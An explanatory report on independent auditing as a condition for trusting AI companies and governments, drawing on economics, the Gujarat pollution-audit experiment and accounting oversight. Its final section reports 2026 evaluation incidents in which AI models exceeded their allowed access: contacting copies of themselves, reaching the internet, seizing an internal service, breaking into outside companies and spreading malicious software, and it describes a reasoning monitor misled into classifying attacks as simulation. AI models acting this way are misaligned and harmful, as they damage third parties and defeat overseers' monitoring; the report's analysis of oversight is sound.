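# Independent auditing and verification as conditions for trusting companies or governments with AI safety

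## Why trust in companies or governments depends on checking their claims

In an independent audit of artificial intelligence (AI), an outside body with access to unpublished company information examines an AI company's safety claims and practices. Most proposals focus on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several laws set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Outside auditors have examined company accounts for generations, and outside inspectors check aircraft and food, but independent auditing of frontier AI is only a few years old.

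Suppose a developer announces that its new model will not help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A hospital group that may buy the model must decide whether to believe this, as must a regulator and a voter who wonders whether the regulator is doing its job. Only the developer saw the tests, and it earns more if the others believe the announcement. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a bargain knows facts the other cannot observe.

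Advocates of auditing conclude from the asymmetry that neither market pressure nor government action can reliably make AI safe until someone independent can check such announcements and has good reason to check them honestly. That conclusion rests on separate claims about markets, governments and penalties, any of which could be wrong.

### What checking involves

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) was an early statement of this idea. It grew out of a 2019 workshop and had contributors from OpenAI, Google and several universities. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. The report proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for evidence and argument to count for or against them. A figure for the computing power used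 to develop a model qualifies, but a promise to "act in a way that aligns with society's interests" is too vague to check.

One method of arguing about such claims comes from nuclear and aviation engineering. An engineer states the claim, sets out the evidence, and argues that the evidence supports the claim. In the virus example, the evidence might be a set of test scores, and the argument would have to explain why low scores on those questions mean little help for a real amateur. Much of the dispute over AI safety claims is about this argument, which a company leaves out if it publishes only its scores.

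Six years later, Miles Brundage led a second, largely different group that wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* distinguishes several terms that people in the field often conflate. An *evaluation* measures something, for instance by putting virology questions to the model and scoring the answers. *Verification* establishes whether a specific claim is true, using evidence that does not depend on the claimant's word. It could check, for example, whether the company tested the same model that it sold, and whether it reported all the tests or only the flattering ones. An *audit* is broader. A qualified examiner reviews an organisation's records, technology and claims, and concludes whether the stated information is accurate or whether the organisation meets a standard. If the examiner comes from outside the organisation and uses non-public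 information, it is a third-party audit. *Assurance* is the confidence that the audit's conclusion deserves, which is lower when the auditor had to rely on the company's unverified statements. The paper proposes four grades of assurance.

The distinctions matter because a company can truthfully advertise one of these activities while its customers mistake it for another. An outside laboratory that tests a model through the public interface has evaluated the model but has not audited the company, and it could not tell whether the company was using a more dangerous version internally. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the access that any customer has at the end of 2025.

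### Why buyers may not reward safety

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the example of used cars to show how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, then every car ought to change hands. At a price of 1, however, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who declines to pay 1. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price p, the average quality on offer is p/2, which a buyer values at only 3p/4, so no car sells.

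AI products sell very well, and buyers can judge most of what they pay for within days, such as whether computer code runs or a translation reads well. But they cannot learn the chance of a rare and serious failure from ordinary use. The lemons problem therefore applies to this one attribute, and instead of a market collapse it predicts that customers will not pay extra for safety they cannot see, so a developer that spends heavily on safety gets little of the money back. The 2026 paper describes the same pressure among frontier developers, where less careful companies can make claims similar to those of careful ones while spending less on caution.

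Better information for buyers would solve only part of this, because much of the possible harm falls on people who buy nothing. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers injures patients who never chose the model. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders external harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million, spares the developer's customers $30 million in expected losses and spares everyone else $300 million. The safeguard is well worth having, but even fully informed customers would pay no more than $30 million for it. An audit can reveal that the safeguard is missing, but someone with power over the developer still has to make it act. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in the first footnote of their 2020 paper that verification alone would be insufficient, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to bring developers' incentives into line with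 the public interest.

Competition adds a third difficulty. A developer that holds a model back for three months of testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. Two developers might both prefer that they both test, yet both rush because neither can see what the other is doing. One of the opening questions in the 2020 report is whether a developer can verify that its competitors "will follow best practices rather than cut corners to gain an advantage." Checks that each side believes would let cautious companies stay cautious. They would not restrain a company that wants to be first whatever its rivals do, and they work poorly if only some companies submit to them, because those companies take on burdens that the others avoid.

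### Why government oversight meets the same difficulty

A government department that checks AI companies' claims also knows less than the companies do. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, point out that the companies hold the detailed and often proprietary knowledge, and that development cycles last weeks or months while regulation takes years. (Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed private verifiers as the remedy.) Governments also find it hard to hire and keep people who could earn far more at the firms they would inspect.

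Such dependence can turn into regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because officials who get their facts from the companies, and who may hope to work for them one day, can come to see most questions the way the companies do. The 2026 paper's cautionary example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose crashes exposed how far the approval system had let the manufacturer certify its own work under commercial pressure. The case is more worrying for AI because aviation has a long-established regulator and one of the best safety records of any industry.

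Governments may also want the technology for themselves. A defence ministry that urgently wants a capable model has reason to accept thin evidence of safety, and a government that believes a rival state is racing ahead has reason to approve a domestic company's system with little scrutiny. When officials then announce that a system is under proper control, the voter is in the same position as the hospital group was at the start. Military uses are often secret, so the voter may be worse off than the customer, who can at least try the product.

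These arguments concern what governments tend to do, and the record so far is mixed. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed. The state also remains necessary despite its weaknesses. Hadfield and Freedman stress that only a government can set a minimum standard that binds every company, decide who pays for harm, or take away a bad auditor's licence. They favour a design often called a regulatory market, in which the state sets the outcomes and competing private bodies do the checking. Brundage and colleagues (2026) likewise want private bodies to do most of the auditing under public oversight. They add the political reason that splitting the work keeps any single institution from holding all the power over AI oversight.

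### When a lapse pays

A simple inequality ties the market and government arguments together. Suppose a developer can save an amount g by skipping a safety measure, that others discover the lapse with probability p, and that discovery costs the developer a penalty F. F may be a fine, a court award or lost business. On average the lapse earns g − p × F, so a company that cares only about money will be deterred when

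p × F ≥ g.

The reasoning goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968 and treated offenders as people who weigh expected gains against expected costs. As an illustration, let the skipped measure save $200 million and let the penalty be $1 billion. The chance of discovery then has to be at least 0.2. With other chances of discovery, the penalty needed to deter the same lapse changes quickly:

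| Chance of discovery (p) | Penalty needed (F) when the lapse saves $200 million |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $400 million |
| 0.2 | $1 billion |
| 0.05 | $4 billion |
| 0.01 | $20 billion |
| 0.001 | $200 billion |

Each extra dollar of penalty adds only p dollars to the expected cost of a lapse, so fines have no effect if p is zero. If p is 0.01, doubling the fine from $1 billion to $2 billion raises the expected cost from $10 million to $20 million, still far less than the $200 million saving.

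Becker's analysis also supports an objection to relying on inspections. Inspectors cost money, whereas a fine only transfers it. If offenders are indifferent to risk, society does best by keeping the probability of detection (p) very low and the fine (F) very large. In theory, multiplying the fine by twenty deters offenders as much as multiplying the probability of detection by twenty, and it costs less.

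Large penalties have several limits in practice. Google's parent could survive a $20 billion penalty, but a younger developer that spends more than it earns might not, and raising a penalty beyond the point of bankruptcy has no further effect. Courts may also be reluctant to impose ruinous penalties for a lapse that has not yet hurt anyone, and Becker acknowledged that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict. He also reported a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the likelihood of conviction than to the severity of the sentence, and early statistical studies of seven felonies usually supported it. Crimes such as robbery and car theft are very different from boardroom decisions, so the limit on what a company can pay is the stronger argument here.

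If a lapse has no consequences when an auditor finds it, F in the inequality is zero, and even an auditor who finds every lapse won't deter anyone.

### Reputation, lawsuits and the case against audits

Some critics think existing market pressures are enough. The closing pages of Akerlof's paper lend them some support by describing how markets cope with hidden quality. Guarantees shift the risk from buyer to seller, and brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere. AI developers sell to the same large businesses year after year, and those businesses can run their own tests, write safety terms into contracts and stop buying. These pressures probably give developers a strong incentive to prevent faults that show up in use, such as unreliable answers or leaked customer data, without any new institution.

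Reputation puts less pressure on companies to be careful as failures become rarer and the victims more distant. Customers cannot punish a company for a flaw that has not yet surfaced, and bystanders have no purchases to withhold. Akerlof observed that where buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group of sellers. Blame is shared in the same way. The 2008 Chinese milk scandal spread distrust to companies that had done nothing wrong, and the accident at Three Mile Island set back the entire nuclear industry. An AI developer that caused such an event would bear only part of the damage to its industry's reputation.

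Others would rely on the courts after harm has occurred. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and rules made in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay in full, whether victims will manage to sue, and what each system costs to run. The first favours liability for AI, because developers understand their models better than any official does, and the threat of a lawsuit leaves them free to use that knowledge. Liability can deter companies even when discovery is unlikely, because the award grows with the harm. Suppose skipping a safeguard saves $200 million but creates a 1 per cent chance of a $50 billion disaster. The expected award is $500 million, so a company that could pay the full award would install the safeguard without any audit.

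If the company could pay only $10 billion, the expected award would drop to $100 million and the lapse would be worth the risk. Economists call a company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes "judgment proof". Insurance does not automatically solve this problem. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) explains that a party with few assets may rationally buy less cover than the harm it could cause, because part of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory cover tends to make the insured more careful when insurers can observe how much care they take, and less careful when insurers cannot. So a liability system built on insurance still needs somebody to check how much care the company takes. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984),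 neither lawsuits nor regulation alone brings risk down to the right level, and using both is generally better. That result supports some checking in advance, but it does not establish that the checking has to be a full audit.

Other critics doubt audits themselves. Auditors may be asked to certify things that nobody yet knows how to measure, and the 2020 report acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified. AI systems change so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within weeks. Companies that know the criteria can meet them while neglecting the underlying risk. Financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public takes a clean audit as a guarantee against fraud although the auditor promised much less. People who read too much into a certificate could be less wary than if there were none. The 2026 paper raises most of these problems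 and proposes better audit design, such as findings that expire and grades of assurance that show how far readers can rely on them. Its contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI models for developers, and of a company that works on insuring AI, so the case for more auditing comes partly from people who would do the work.

Audits may also favour incumbents. The cost of preparing for one is negligible for the largest developers but a significant burden for a newcomer, and established companies sometimes welcome rules for that reason. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by covering only the biggest developers, but then a dangerous model from a small developer would go unaudited.

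Auditors have long been accused of going easy on the clients who pay them. Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed in accounting scandals, had outside auditors, and Brundage and colleagues (2026) cite them as warnings about auditors who draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. In the deterrence condition, p is the chance that a lapse is exposed, which requires an auditor to both find it and report it. If an auditor finds half of all lapses and reports one in ten of those, p is 0.05, and the $1 billion penalty deters only lapses that save $50 million or less.

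## A field experiment on auditors paid by the factories they audit

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues repeated private auditors' measurements of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat and compared the results to find out how often the auditors held back what they knew. They also ran a randomised experiment to see whether auditors would report more honestly if the factories no longer chose and paid them.

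### The old system

Gujarat's Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court, responding to the perceived failure of the board's inspections, required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. The plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, sampled the waste water and the boiler chimney emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

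The scheme had safeguards against the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed science and engineering degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify auditors whose reports proved inaccurate.

Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At the average price paid, many auditors cannot have taken all the required samples. In a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) add that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit. Good auditors were leaving, as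 good sellers do in Akerlof's used-car market. The board thought so little of the reports that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factory owners even asked the High Court, unsuccessfully, to scrap the audits because the board did not follow them up.

### What the researchers changed

The researchers randomly assigned new rules to half of 633 smaller plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. After they removed plants that turned out to be exempt from audits, 473 remained, 233 under the new rules and 240 under the old ones.

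Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later, measuring the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" could happen but not when.

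In the second year the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of that year, the colleges made the same unannounced visits to a sample of plants still under the old rules. The researchers did not warn the auditors or pass the results to the board, so these visits showed how auditors behaved when they expected no check.

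### How much the auditors had been hiding

The clearest case was soot and dust from boiler chimneys, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, but in the backchecks, 59 per cent did. Auditors reported that 73 per cent of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with only 19 per cent in the backchecks.

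The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit but the backchecks did not, so the bunching can't be explained by plants cleaning up exactly as much as the law demands. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, perhaps because writing down a figure just under the limit costs an auditor less than measuring and documenting a very low one. Across all the pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit.

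The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent but did not end them. For soot and dust, auditors still placed 39 per cent of plants in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. However, a stricter test, which compared these firms' readings with the backchecks, gave a less certain result.

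### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant) lower under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28 per cent.

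The reduction in pollution varied by pollutant and by plant. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. Most of the overall reduction came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of plants, and a few extreme readings under the old rules also affected the estimate. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the overall reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

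The pattern fits the way the board punished plants. It reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from a truthful report. In the year before the experiment, the board had punished about 10 per cent of the plants by cutting off their water or electricity.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform added only about $400 per plant per year for proper audits and $180 for backchecks. They used pollution charges from China and Colombia to value the cleaner air and water at $7,275 per plant, but they called the calculation tentative and could not rule out that the reform had no net benefit to society.

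### Which part of the reform worked

The plants under the new rules received all the changes together, so the experiment measured their combined effect and cannot show how much of it came from random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee or the backchecks. The sample was too small to test each one separately.

Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it began only in the second year. At the start of that year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump under the old rules. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The inference is weaker than the main result because it assumes that nothing else changed for those plants at the same time.

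Duflo and colleagues expected the parts of the reform to depend on one another. With backchecks alone, an auditor could still win business through a reputation for leniency. With a higher fee alone, the auditor might keep the extra money without doing better work. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. A government that copied only the cheapest part would have no evidence from Gujarat that that part works on its own.

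### Why more government inspections did little

If audits by private firms were so unreliable, the board might have done better to send more of its own inspectors. The same team tested this in a parallel experiment on about 960 plants, for which the project hired recently retired board staff to make extra visits to a random half. Duflo and colleagues gave these preliminary results per plant:

| Outcome | Extra inspections | Usual inspections |
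|---|---|---|
| Inspections per year | 3.14 | 1.39 |
| Citations for violations | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Warnings of closure | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Orders to close | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Water or electricity cut off | 0.042 | 0.040 |

Citations and warnings roughly doubled, but the differences in closures and disconnections could have arisen by chance. Pollution fell about half as much as in the audit experiment, and that fall could also have arisen by chance. The margin of error was wide, though, and the two experiments do not establish that improving audits works better than adding inspections.

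*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) suggested that the extra visits did little because they went to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In simulations, inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. An earlier version of the paper (2014) estimated that an average inspection in the extra-visits group cost plants about half as much as one in the other group, because random visits were less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

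Random selection worked well for backchecks because they were meant to make every auditor expect that their work might be checked, but it is a poor way to find the few worst offenders. The board's judgement also needed good data, however. The 2018 analysis found that the board knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

### When a lenient report pays

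The auditor's decision has the same form as the deterrence condition for companies. Let V be the future profit that a lenient report protects, q the chance that someone exposes the report as false, and L what the auditor loses on exposure. An auditor who cares only about money will be lenient when

V > q × L.

Suppose an audit team has fifteen clients, the most that Gujarat allowed, makes a profit of 15,000 rupees a year on each, and expects to keep each for two more years. The team would lose a client by reporting honestly on its dirty plant, so V is 30,000 rupees. If exposed for leniency, the team would lose its certificate and all fifteen clients, so L is 450,000 rupees. Leniency is more profitable if q, the chance of exposure, is below 30,000/450,000, or 6.7 per cent. If nobody checks and q is 1 per cent, the expected loss from leniency is 4,500 rupees. If backchecks raise q to 20 per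 cent, the expected loss is 90,000 rupees and honesty is more profitable.

That result is fragile. If other plants hear about the honest report and six clients leave instead of one, V rises to 180,000 rupees and the backchecks no longer deter leniency. Random assignment removes this problem because plants can't leave, which brings V close to zero. Backchecks also fail as a deterrent if the board rarely acts on their findings. If it strikes off only one exposed auditor in ten, the expected loss falls to 9,000 rupees, and the auditor profits from leniency even when only one client is at stake.

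Becker's reasoning would imply that backchecks should be very rare and the penalty enormous. Duflo and colleagues rejected that option partly because the law limited the board's penalties, and partly because rare backchecks invite bribery. The fewer samples an auditor is judged on, the more the auditor gains by bribing the person who takes them.

### Arthur Andersen and the inspectors of auditors

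Arthur Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company that had hidden large debts, collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than auditing. The total was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by the arithmetic above, the firm had good reason to give up the client to protect its name. But the Houston partners who handled the account depended heavily on Enron and would bear only part of the damage to the wider firm, so V and L should be measured for the people who sign the report.

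Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002, after a conviction for obstructing justice that the US Supreme Court overturned in 2005. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, also passed in 2002, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted the law to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The reform raised q and L but left V largely unchanged, because companies still choose and pay their auditors.

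Research on the PCAOB suggests that this helped. Some countries did not let American inspectors in, so Phillip Lamoreaux, in a 2016 article, could compare auditors of US-listed foreign companies who were open to inspection with those who were not. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news once inspections had begun, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. Both studies rely on indirect signs of quality, whereas the Gujarat team could compare each report with a second measurement.

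### Paying auditors to look harder

An honest auditor with poor tools can miss a dangerous flaw, and good tools for examining AI are expensive to develop. In *Both eyes open*, Bova (2024) used game theory to study how a government could pay for these tools when it cannot tell good auditors from bad ones.

In the main version of the model, an auditor who invests in better tools catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while one who does not invest never catches any. Investing leaves the auditor one unit of money worse off. Companies see which kind of auditor they face before they decide how careful to be.

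If a government offers auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, it discourages good auditing wherever good auditing is an effective deterrent. Companies behave safely when their auditor is good, so that auditor collects no bounty and is still one unit worse off for having invested in auditing well. Auditors then stop investing, and companies go back to cutting corners.

Bova's alternative is to pay every auditor a sum g and take it back if the auditor missed unsafe conduct. An auditor that invests in good tools keeps g − 1 after paying for them, because its clients behave. If it doesn't invest, its clients cut corners and the government reclaims the whole payment. Auditors therefore earn more by investing whenever g is greater than 1. In simulations with g at 1.2, good auditing became common, though not universal, in the situations where society would want companies to be careful.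 Paying even a fifth of the money as bounties eliminated the effect.

Gujarat's accuracy bonus had a similar advantage, because an auditor at a clean plant could earn the top rate just by measuring correctly. Both schemes need someone to discover what the auditor missed. Engineering colleges did this in Gujarat. Bova's model assumes that the government can monitor AI companies well enough to do it, which is a demanding assumption. The model also leaves out collusion between companies and auditors. It starts with fifty AI companies and fifty auditors, and with about ten companies, the payments did less to encourage good auditing where it was needed.

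### How far this carries over to AI

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* says it is reasonable to assume that adapted versions of the reforms would produce similar results in other audit markets. But the journal article warns that its findings may not apply to other sectors, or even to environmental rules in other countries. For AI, that warning seems right about some parts of the reform and too cautious about others.

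The small number of AI developers makes the conflict of interest worse. If an auditor has n equally valuable clients, loses one by being honest and loses them all if caught being lenient, the auditor gains by leniency whenever q, the chance of being caught, is below 1/n. With fifteen clients, a 7 per cent chance is enough to keep the auditor honest. With two clients it has to be 50 per cent, far more than a 20 per cent backcheck would provide, and an auditor with a single client never gains by honesty. Independent funding therefore matters more in AI than it did in Gujarat, because it lowers V directly. Random assignment would probably achieve less, because a developer that draws from three or four qualified auditors will soon meet the same ones again, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment.

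A more basic difficulty is that AI test results are harder to compare than chimney readings. If an auditor's chimney reading disagrees with the backcheck, that is evidence against the auditor, because the auditor and the backchecker used the same method. But two honest teams testing whether a model can help make a virus may get different answers because one is better at drawing out what the model can do. Paying auditors for agreement could then penalise the better team, or lead auditors to predict what the second team will find.

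Some parts of an AI audit are easier to repeat than a pollution reading. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a stored copy of a model stays the same, so a second team can run the same test on it months later. The team can also check whether the first auditor examined the model that the company sold and reported every result. Such backchecks would catch an auditor who skipped the work or hid the findings, but they would not settle whether the tests were the right ones.

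Regulators could also test auditors of AI models in a way that was impractical in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues discuss a proposal by the economist David Rahman in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. The equivalent for pollution would be to ask a factory to pollute more, which they thought impractical. With AI, a regulator could have someone insert a known flaw into a copy of the model and see whether the auditor reports it. However, flaws made for a test may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

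The figure of 29 per cent false readings comes from small private firms in a market where many clients wanted the cheapest acceptable report, and is not an estimate of dishonesty among AI auditors. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the larger, mostly non-profit institutions that audit Gujarat's biggest polluters care more about their reputations and have less reason to distort results, though they had no data on these institutions. Some organisations that test AI models, such as METR, are also non-profits.

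Gujarat made random assignment of auditors compulsory statewide in 2015, and software now picks the auditor. 3ie, which helped fund the study, attributes the adoption partly to the courts' long supervision of industrial pollution and to broad agreement, even among factories and auditors, that the old system did not work. The regulator had also taken part in the study from the start and already had the legal power to require audits.

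## What AI companies' own checks missed in 2026, and the White House accord

In Gujarat, engineering colleges could visit a factory and repeat an auditor's measurement. Frontier AI developers usually take the only measurements of their own safety, so outsiders rarely learn what those measurements missed. An exception came in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking skills. The disclosures that followed revealed a good deal about who noticed the break-ins and how late.

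In such tests, a model is told to attack a practice target. OpenAI and Anthropic ran them without the safeguards that protect their released products, to measure the most a model could do. They relied on a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world, to keep the tests harmless.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on 16 July that an AI system had broken into its computers. In the announcement, quoted by the software developer Willison, the company said the model was "still not known". Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. During a hacking test, they had looked for the answers and inferred that Hugging Face might hold them. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

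OpenAI's first statement said its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the fuller, less flattering timeline OpenAI published on 26 August, an internal team saw a model in late May leaving messages for other copies of itself and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that models had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline and tightened its security. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day models were back on the internet.

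When Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alarm about OpenAI's own network led investigators to a store of stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys. Hugging Face recognised some of them the next day, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence.

OpenAI took nine days to learn that its models were inside another company's systems, almost eight weeks after its staff first saw the warning signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message-passing or grasp its significance. The company also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would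 have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

A worse possibility is that OpenAI's managers disregarded warnings, in which case better monitoring would not help. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the models began hacking outside systems.

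### The case that Anthropic's first search missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

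The earliest of these incidents happened in April. In one, a model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of its data. In another, a model published malicious software, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour, and the model then got into a security company's systems. In the third, a model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

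The models reached the internet through a connection that Irregular, an outside firm that built the tests, had left open, not by breaking out of a sandbox. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In its instructions, Anthropic had told the models that there was no connection.

On 9 September, Anthropic reported that its July search had been incomplete. It had wanted to disclose quickly and had a great many transcripts (saved records of what a model did in each run) to check, so it used an "agentic search", in which an AI system does the searching. The search missed a whole set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR, which was to investigate the incidents. The transcripts showed that an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out a fourth break-in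 in January, about seven months before anyone at Anthropic knew of it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

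This result is reassuring about the original mistake of leaving out relevant records, but it is weaker evidence that Claude recognised every serious incident in the records it reviewed. A search that catches only 70 per cent of such incidents would still find all four known ones about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Anthropic also reported that one of its newer monitoring tools would have missed the booby-trapped software, because the model's written reasoning led the tool to classify everything as a simulation. The wider search did catch that case, but an outside team could test the search more thoroughly by planting unfamiliar incidents among the records.

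Anthropic also changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it took at face value the models' written statements that they were in a simulation, and it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer intends. By September it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the software, usually carried on even when there were stronger signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Anthropic now described biased reasoning and recklessness, and regretted relying so heavily on what the model "said it believed".

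Reruns also weakened an encouraging finding from July. Anthropic had noted that its newest model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real, which was consistent with the idea that more advanced models behave better. In the reruns, that model usually continued, so the original stop may have been luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its checks before release.

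An auditor who confirmed only the dates and numbers in the July post would have missed the most important error, which was in the interpretation. Anthropic does deserve credit for publishing a correction that made its own model look worse.

### Meta's shorter account

In early August, Mann, a reporter for the technology publication The Information, reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Mann relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

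According to Fortune (2026), this report came out on 6 August and Meta confirmed it afterwards, but a letter to Mark Zuckerberg from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August. If Fortune has the order right, the case offers little evidence about whether Meta would have come forward without a leak. The senator questioned Meta's containment, its monitoring and its process for authorising weaker safeguards during tests.

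The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta blaming a configuration error by Irregular, the firm involved in Anthropic's cases. Irregular said this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Huo (2026), a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". It remains unclear when the break-in happened and how long it went unnoticed.

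Irregular's role suggests that outside testing is not safer in itself. Two developers hired Irregular, and the same kind of error exposed outsiders to both companies' models. Anthropic also conducted its July review with Irregular, so both parties to the misunderstanding were investigating their own mistake.

### How the incidents came to light

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
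|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 20 July | Break-in: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three | April or later | Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR | August | 9 September |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 5 or 6 August |

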